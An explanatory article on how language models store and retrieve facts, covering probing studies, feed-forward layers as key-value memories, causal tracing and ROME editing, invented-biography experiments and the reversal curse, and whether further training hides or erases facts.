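# Stored and Retrievable Facts in Language Models, and How Post-Training Can Hide Facts Without Erasing Them

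## What does it mean for a language model to store a fact, and to have access to it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers make one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word well across a huge collection of documents. The finished model can reproduce many facts from those documents without looking anything up, but it gets others wrong. The weights can hold a fact that a particular question fails to bring out, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to distinguish such facts from those a model never learned. The problem is more acute when a model answers correctly, goes through more training, and then answers wrongly, because the training may have erased the fact or only blocked access to it.

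*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a quiz question that asks which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. If a grader marks a model's answer wrong, the fact may never have entered the weights, perhaps because the training documents rarely mention the club. It may instead be an access failure, in which the weights hold the fact and the model would name the club when completing an article about the band's early years, but this question does not retrieve it. Or it may be an expression failure, in which the model retrieves the fact but puts it badly, for example by mentioning Oasis in the second of three paragraphs about Manchester clubs when the scoring rule accepts only the name of a band.

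Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Calderon and colleagues point out that the remedy for a missing fact is a larger model or broader training data, while the remedy for a fact that is encoded (held in the weights in some form) but not retrieved is to change the later stages of training. An expression failure may need only a different answer format. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, apply the same distinctions to models that have lost accuracy after further training, and argue that a lower score on open questions does not by itself show that any fact is gone.

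A model that fails to express what it knows can appear to have forgotten it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which examines models further trained to reason in Greek, reports a drop of 3.0 percentage points on commonsense questions, with declines in all twelve retrained versions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, scores instead rose by 1.7 points.

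### Weights, tokens and training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. At every layer the model computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position, and this vector is the hidden state at that position. The final hidden state at the last position, *h*, determines what comes next:

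probabilities of the next token = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and *b* is a list of constants. The expression *Wh* + *b* gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The model then adds a likely token to the text and repeats the calculation.

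This procedure produces the name "Oasis" if its logit is higher than those of the other candidates, without looking up a record under that name. The logit depends on the hidden state, which depends on the wording of the whole question, so the same weights can produce a fact after one phrase and fail to produce it after another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on sentences like "The capital of X is Y" and may complete that sentence correctly but fail after "Capital of X:".

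In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Most of a model's facts come from this stage. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights in the same way, but on example inputs paired with desired outputs, such as medical exam questions with worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more likely. Unlearning, another kind of post-training, aims to make a model lose chosen information without retraining it from scratch.

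Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and adds a trainable correction, called an adapter, so that the model computes with *W*₀ + *BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* are long and thin, so they contain far fewer numbers than *W*₀. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*₀. Chen and colleagues use the fact that turning off the adapter restores the model exactly as it was before fine-tuning. This makes LoRA convenient for experiments on forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the adapted model has lost a fact, because that depends on *W*₀ and *BA* combined.

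### Availability and accessibility in human memory

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before it arose for language models. Someone who hears a list of words and repeats half of it may have lost the other half, or may still have it in memory but be unable to retrieve it. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) calls information available if it is in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of a person who cannot produce an acquaintance's name but may recall it later, or pick it out from a set of names.

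Tulving and Pearlstone tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and analyzed the records of 929. Each student heard a taped list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The tape gave each category's name before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". The students were told to remember the words but not the category names. Half of each class then received a booklet with blank numbered lines (free recall), and the other half received a booklet that listed the category names as cues. Nobody knew in advance who would get which booklet. Both groups had the same experience until the test, so a difference in how many words they recalled could not come from what they had stored.

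Students with cues recalled more words on average for all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where students with cues recalled an average of about 35 words and students without cues about 15 or 16, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%. The students who had started without cues then took a second test with the category names provided. Their scores rose on every list but one, but never quite matched those of the students who had cues from the start.

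A category name could help a student guess: someone who sees "four-footed animals" could write "cow" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable difference, where the cued students wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Based on published norms for which words people think of first in each category, the expected number of correct guesses among those extra words was 0.16. The actual advantage in correct words was more than ten times that. They concluded that many unrecalled words were still in storage, but allowed that others might have decayed.

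Tulving and Pearlstone gave students category names as cues, so the students still had to produce the words themselves. This choice of test matters for the later work on models. Recall means producing the answer from memory, and recognition means selecting it from supplied candidates. Another way to look for hidden memories is to show that people recognize words they could not recall. Tulving and Pearlstone thought this comparison was only partly relevant, because a recognition test supplies the word itself, and a person may have enough information to recognize a word but not enough to reproduce it.

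People can also fail to recognize words they can recall, so recognition is not simply an easier test. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they could go through the list twice without error. On a recognition test for the second word of each pair, they failed to identify about 10% of the words. The first word of a pair was evidently a better cue than seeing the answer itself.

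Language models are in one respect easier to test than people. A memory test can change a person's memory, which is why Tulving and Pearlstone drew few conclusions from their second round of testing. Asking a model a question doesn't change its weights, so a researcher can test exactly the same stored information with a thousand differently worded questions.

### Early tests of language models as knowledge bases

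Researchers began asking this question about language models in 2019, using systems that are now only of historical interest. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one sentence template for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or official language, and tested several models on about 34,000 facts. The best was the larger version of BERT, a Google model with 340 million weights trained to restore missing words. It ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts, compared with 22.0% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer for the relation.

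Even when BERT's first choice in this test was wrong, it often ranked the correct word highly. Across the test, the correct word was among its top ten candidates about 60% of the time and among its top hundred about 80%. For example, BERT gave Florence, the correct birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, almost the same probability as Rome, but the test counted an error because Rome was slightly ahead. Petroni and colleagues also saw that other templates could do better or worse than theirs, so they called their score a lower bound on what the models held.

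Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, showed how loose that bound was. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first, which is correct, so whether BERT appeared to know the fact depended on the template. Jiang and colleagues mined more templates from Wikipedia and made others by paraphrasing. For the smaller version of BERT, accuracy rose from 31.1% with the handwritten templates to 34.1% with the best single template for each relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of many. When a fact counted as present if any one template retrieved it, the figure was about 50%. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which used a larger collection of prompts and newer models, reached a similar conclusion, that even the best template for a relation reveals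 less than the model holds.

Counting every correct answer as stored knowledge overstates what a model knows, because a model given many chances will sometimes be right by luck or from shallow cues. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this early work, reports that BERT could guess answers from the words in the question and that its accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement.

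Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found a more serious fault in the search for better prompts. The search uses a training set of facts that don't appear in the test but still carry information about its answers. A simple word-counting classifier, trained only on those facts and using no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It had learned, for example, that a body with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then ran the prompt search on a network with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, and still found prompts that produced some correct answers. Their own method reached 48.6% on BERT, but some of its gain over earlier methods came from the search rather than from knowledge stored in the model.

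Around the same time, researchers moved from fill-in-the-blank prompts to ordinary questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer trivia and web-search questions without any supplied documents. They named the task closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. Scores rose with model size, going from 29.1% with 220 million weights to 50.1% with 11 billion on the trivia set.

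Roberts and colleagues also read 150 answers that the automatic scoring had rejected, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Twenty differed from the official answer only in phrasing. For example, the model gave Kate Mulgrew's full name when asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, and the exact-match rule marked it wrong. Another 20 were correct answers missing from the official list, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article they came from. After correcting for these problems, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%. Automatic scoring had given one of their largest models 36.2% on the same questions.

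### Telling a hidden fact from an erased one

A model may answer a question correctly and then, after further training, fail to answer it. The main question is what observation would show that the fact is still in the weights. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy at a single moment cannot show this, because it is zero whether the fact is hidden or erased.

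The experiment with the word lists suggests that, to show a model still stores a fact it fails to produce, we need to see it produce the fact again after a change that does not itself supply the fact. The change might be a new wording, an adjustment to a hidden state, or more training on unrelated material. Palit and colleagues found an unusually clear example of recovery after unrelated training. They trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and later partly returned. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the recovered information must have survived in the weights.

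A claim that a treatment recovered a stored fact also needs a control, like the check on guessing. The same treatment should fail to produce the fact in a model that never learned it. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the treatment taught the answer or made it easy to guess, as the prompt searches did with random networks. Retraining on the lost facts themselves is the extreme case, since it would teach them to a blank model too.

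One well-controlled recovery is enough to show that a fact survived, but a failed attempt shows only that one cue did not work. A case for erasure therefore needs many failures, using methods that do recover other facts from the same model, and a better method could still overturn it. Claims of survival need equal care. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting as lost access because the model still gave a high probability to one statement of each fact. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because its experiments did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

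A fact can also be somewhere between hidden and erased. Logits vary by degree, and a correct answer can fall from first place to second, or to five-hundredth, as training continues. Further training may both weaken a stored fact and block access to it, in which case a good cue will restore some of the lost answers and leave the rest wrong.

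## Where is a fact held in the weights, and how is it read out?

A language model keeps no separate record of each fact, so there is no single entry that a developer could delete. When a model names a company's owner, the answer comes from a long calculation involving a large share of its weights, and further training can disturb that calculation at many points. Researchers have worked out the main steps by interfering with the calculation in one place at a time and measuring the effect on the answer.

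### From the prompt to the answer

Consider the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a good model completes with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the answer. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

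new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The model predicts the answer from the last position, the word "by". Only attention moves information between positions, so it must bring any information about Beats Music that affects the prediction to "by".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this bottleneck to find out when each piece of information arrives. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights in 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights in 28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to earlier words, a few neighboring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered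 it by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the critical information about the subject.

By that point, the hidden state at the end of the subject's name contains much more than the name. To read it, Geva, Bastings and colleagues put it through the model's output step, as if it were the final hidden state, and looked at the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The same test on the average of the input vectors for the name's tokens gave only about 4% in GPT-2, so the layers had added most of this information. Early feed-forward layers contributed the most. Switching off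 their output for ten layers in a row cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

The model then has to pick one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the final answer first, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent word. Some of the facts also seem to be in the attention weights. An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, and in 30% of the cases where attention ranked the answer first in GPT-2 (39% in GPT-J), the weights of a single head linked the subject's tokens to the answer.

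In this account, recall has three steps: early layers enrich the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and attention extracts the matching attribute. The account was tested only on correct predictions and fits about 70% of them, so it doesn't show which step breaks down when recall fails. The steps may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that Alibaba's Qwen models rely more on attention.

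### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical model's weights. Each is made up of thousands of units called neurons, and every neuron has an input vector *k* and an output vector *v*. The layer multiplies the incoming hidden state *x* by each input vector to get a single number, sets negative results to zero (or does something similar), and uses what remains to weight the output vectors:

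feed-forward output = Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Here *f* is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this formula is almost the same as the one for a type of artificial memory in which each stored item has a key, which determines when the item is relevant, and a value, which the memory returns.

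They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

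The evidence about values was weaker. If a neuron stored a fact by itself, its output vector should favor the word that follows the text that most activates it. In the upper layers, the vector's top-ranked word matched that next word for at most 3.5% of neurons, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron. So even in the study that introduced the memory description, most predictions came from combinations of neurons.

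### Two facts in one matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore applied the memory description to the whole matrix of output vectors instead of to single neurons. They treated it as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. In this version the key is the vector that stands for the subject, namely the pattern of activity across all the neurons when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The value is the answer paired with it. If *k*₁ to *k*ₙ are the keys and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ the answer vectors, the simplest such memory is

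*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

Each term is a full-sized matrix, made by multiplying every number in the answer vector by every number in the key. (*W* here is a matrix inside a feed-forward layer, not the output matrix that produces the logits.) To question the memory with a key *q*, we multiply *W* by *q*. A candidate with answer vector *a* then gets the score

*a*ᵀ*Wq* = (*a* · *v*₁)(*k*₁ · *q*) + (*a* · *v*₂)(*k*₂ · *q*) + …

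Every stored fact contributes to a candidate answer's score, in proportion to how similar the fact's key is to the question's key and how similar its answer is to the candidate.

Suppose we store two facts: the Space Needle is in Seattle, and the CN Tower is in Toronto. Both subjects are observation towers in North American cities, so their keys are similar, say (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for the CN Tower. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6. Let the answer vectors be (1, 0) for Seattle and (0, 1) for Toronto. Adding the two terms gives a matrix *W* with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

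When the question supplies the Space Needle key, *Wq* is (1, 0.6). Seattle scores 1, and Toronto scores 0.6 only because the two facts' keys overlap. The margin is 0.4, or one minus the overlap. If these scores were logits and Seattle and Toronto were the only candidates, the model would give Seattle a probability of about 60%, compared with 73% if the keys did not overlap.

Now suppose an unusual wording produces the key (0.8, 0.6), which lies between the two stored keys but closer to the CN Tower's. Seattle scores 0.8 and Toronto 0.96. The memory returns the wrong city even though *W* has not changed, which is a simple example of an access failure.

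Real keys have thousands of numbers, which reduces the leakage. Two random vectors of length 1 with 4,096 numbers each typically overlap by about 0.016. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix built from the same kind of sum, which returns clean answers because its input vectors are nearly at right angles. Keys for related subjects are not random, so they can overlap more. Fine-tuning on new facts adds terms to the same sum, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) finds that forgetting grows with the overlap between new and stored facts.

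Training can also find a better matrix than the simple sum. Meng and colleagues define *W* as the matrix that comes closest to turning every key into its value, which cancels leakage where possible. In the example, that matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns exactly (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the CN Tower. The unusual wording still gives the wrong answer, scoring 0.35 for Seattle and 0.75 for Toronto, so storing both facts perfectly doesn't guarantee that every wording will retrieve them.

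### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the network the lookup takes place. They ran GPT-2 three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the clean run, they recorded every hidden state. On the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. On the third run, they corrupted the name again but restored one hidden state to its value from the clean run. If this made the right answer more probable, that hidden state carried information that mattered for the fact.

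Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

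If that is right, changing the matrix in one of those layers should change the fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does this in three steps. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the key *k*\*, by averaging the neurons' activity at the end of "Space Needle" over a set of texts with different openings. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it adds a correction to the matrix:

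new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one, scaled so that the new matrix turns *k*\* into exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia and is used to keep the correction from affecting other subjects. If the memory holds only the two towers, *C*⁻¹*k*\* for the Space Needle is (1, −0.75), at right angles to the CN Tower's key. The edit can then change the Space Needle's value to anything without changing the CN Tower's.

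ROME was tested on 7,500 facts, each paired with a false answer. It made the false answer more probable than the true one nearly every time with the original wording, and 96.4% of the time with new wordings. For similar subjects that the edit was not supposed to affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. Each edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

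In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that this evidence for facts being held in the middle feed-forward layers is weaker than it looks. Earlier comparisons had averaged over many facts, so they checked one fact at a time. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit worked at that layer. If an edit works by rewriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact.

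They found no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still changed them.

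Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less probable. In every combination, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. This suggests that the result with ROME wasn't just due to its high average score at layer 6 (99%), which could have left too little room for differences to show up.

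Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original. Hase and colleagues did not test the override explanation, but if it is right, an edit can change the model's answer without removing the original fact. ROME changes the weights of a single layer, so if the Space Needle's location is stored in layer 18 and an edit at layer 6 makes the model answer "Paris", the weights that held "Seattle" are unchanged.

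### Many small contributions

The answer also can't usually be traced to a single location because several parts of the network contribute to it. Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, find that several mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer, and that each may be too weak to produce it alone. Suppose one part of the network raises the scores of every word connected with the Space Needle, including "tower", "Seattle" and "1962", while another raises the scores of all city names. Neither part singles out Seattle, but only Seattle gets both increases. They tested only a small set of facts, so it is unclear how much of a model's knowledge works this way.

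More recent work at the AI company Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by studying individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off and looked at what each one adds to the output. They report that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Neurons also contribute to more than one fact. In a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing that neuron to suppress one fact would therefore weaken the other.

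Facts can be spread out within feed-forward layers and still depend on those layers much more than on attention. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, varying which weights could change. The model learned 94.1% of the new facts when they updated only the feed-forward weights, 1.0% when they updated only the attention weights, and 94.6% when they updated all the weights.

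This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Qwen models rely on attention to recall facts, because that experiment disturbed the recall of facts from pretraining, while this one tested where fine-tuning can write new ones. As with tracing and editing, the best place to change a fact may not be the place that supplies it.

### How many facts fit

Researchers can measure how much knowledge a whole model holds, even if nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial collections of facts whose information content they could calculate exactly. They measured it in bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely answers, for example, takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Their models could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights can hold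 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than the contents of the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

The estimate held when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8 bits each, so facts took up about a quarter of the space. They made the estimate under controlled conditions and found that capacity also depends on training length, model design and data quality. For example, models stored considerably more when each training document began with the name of its source website, apparently because they could learn which sites were rich in facts.

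A later study by Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. It measured memorization of training data in general, so its estimate need not match the earlier figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the two and treats 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range.

At 2 bits per weight, a 10-bit answer takes up the capacity of five weights. This is an average over the whole model, and no particular five weights hold the answer. We also can't determine from a model's total capacity which facts it has stored, or whether an ordinary question would retrieve them.

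### What it means for a fact to be stored

In the associative-memory formula, each entry of *W* is a sum with a contribution from every fact. The two-tower example doesn't show this, because its answer vectors are so simple that each fact has its own row. In a real layer, the facts are mixed in the same numbers, and the same fact may also have contributions in other layers. But there still either is or isn't a key that makes the right answer score highest. So calling a fact stored describes what the weights as a whole do with some input, not where the fact is located.

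Hiding a fact is still different from erasing it. In the earlier matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), further training could hide the Seattle fact by strengthening the link between the Space Needle's key and Toronto, so that the rows become (1, 0) and (1.1, 0.8). For the Space Needle, the memory then gives Toronto 1.1 and Seattle 1, so the answer is wrong. Training could instead erase the fact by removing the Seattle term, which leaves rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The answer is again Toronto, with a score of 0.6 to Seattle's 0.

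A test that records only the top answer gives the same result for both matrices. In the matrix with the stronger Toronto link, Seattle is a close second, and with a slightly different key, (0.8, −0.6), it scores highest again, 0.8 to 0.4. In the matrix without the Seattle term, Seattle scores zero for every key. Researchers can't read the separate terms off a real model's weights this way, so they rely on indirect tests.

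## Why can a model learn a fact and still fail to answer a question about it?

A model that has trained on a fact could fail a question about it for two reasons. It may have learned the fact weakly, so that the right answer's score rose but is still below those of other candidates. In the two-tower memory, this would be a Seattle term multiplied by a small number. Or it may have learned the fact well, but the question produces a key unlike the one paired with the answer. More training on the same sentences should fix the first problem but may do nothing for the second, because it strengthens the answer's link to a key that the question never produces.

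These explanations are hard to separate in a commercial model because outsiders don't know which sentences it trained on or how often. Researchers therefore invent facts and control every training sentence that contains them.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li did this in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that also contains their capacity estimate. They made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave these facts in a fixed order, beginning with a sentence like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the model with the same questions about the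 other half, whose biographies it had seen but about whom it had seen no questions.

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time when continuing the biographies, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, with 33% correct. With five biographies per person, differently worded and with the sentences shuffled, overall accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording without shuffling gave 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five times gave 70%.

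Weak learning is unlikely to explain the 9.7%. The failure persisted in a model more than five times as large that had seen each biography 1,350 times. LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves most of the original weights unchanged, also failed, so training on questions had probably not overwritten the facts.

To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's hidden states. They froze the network, apart from a small adjustment to its input vectors, and trained a probe to name the person's employer from the final hidden state at various points in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe was right about 2% of the time or less, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached 99.5%. In the model trained on varied biographies, it was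 right 99.9% of the time before the text had mentioned any attribute.

So the first model had linked the employer to the name followed by a particular birthday, city, university and major, not to the name alone. In key-value terms, the value was in the weights, but its key was most of a biography, and a question supplies only the name. A second probe, which saw only the name, supports this reading, because its accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across the training sets.

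Data about other people can also change how a model stores a fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. They also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Their text had not changed, so the model must have learned from the celebrities to attach attributes to names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

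### Facts that work in only one direction

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether a model trained on biographies that begin with a person's name can name the person when given all six attributes. Accuracy was close to zero, even for the first name alone, and even after training on five shuffled biographies with the full name in every sentence. It improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the first appearance of the name.

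Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure in *The Reversal Curse*, and the paper's title became the common name for it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on short statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either all with the name first or all with the description first.

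When the description came first in training, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the correct description from the name 50.0% of the time and the correct name from the description 0.0% of the time. Using larger models, training on more data and adding extra facts in both orders made no difference. The models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

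If a model has weakly learned the reverse link, it should give the correct name a somewhat higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, and found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes. In the BERT results, by contrast, the right word was often close behind the top prediction.

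They tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that it leads to B. That update need not make B lead to A. The same asymmetry appears in the associative memory. The Space Needle term, *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ, turns the Space Needle's key into the answer vector for Seattle. To go from Seattle back to the Space Needle, the layer would have to multiply by the transpose of the matrix, with rows and columns exchanged, which a feed-forward layer never does. Someone with the matrix could recover the link in both directions, but the network can follow it in only one, as with ROME's edits.

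But not every failed reversal is a fault. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, "Anya was born in Princeton" doesn't imply that someone born in Princeton is Anya. A fair test needs a description that fits only one person, as the fictional celebrities' descriptions were meant to do.

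The problem also seemed to affect real facts. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues treat these results as weaker evidence because they could not check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

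### Training on reversed text

If a model can follow a link only in the direction it was trained on, an obvious remedy is to train it in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this by giving the model every text twice, once normally and once backwards. A sentence that starts with "Cruise was born" and ends with Mary Lee Pfeiffer then also appears in a version that starts with Pfeiffer and ends with "born was Cruise".

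The procedure's success depends on which pieces of text stay intact. If it reverses individual words, the model learns names backwards and barely improves on the fictional celebrities. Keeping names whole works much better, as does cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the chunks. With the chunk method, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights went from 0% to 99.0% accuracy at naming a celebrity from the description when training had put the name first. When training had put the description first, its accuracy at producing the description from the name rose from 4.0% to 70.0%.

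With reversed training, the biography problem also appeared in the other direction. After Golovneva and colleagues applied it to the invented biographies, the model could give a person's full name from all six attributes about 99% of the time, but its accuracy from the birth date alone was still zero. The name comes last in a reversed biography, so the model had linked it to all the attributes together. One attribute was not enough to retrieve the name, just as the name alone had not been enough to retrieve the attributes before.

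Pretraining partly on reversed text produced small gains on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights this way, and it named the celebrity child of a given parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. Both figures are low partly because the models were small and had not been fine-tuned.

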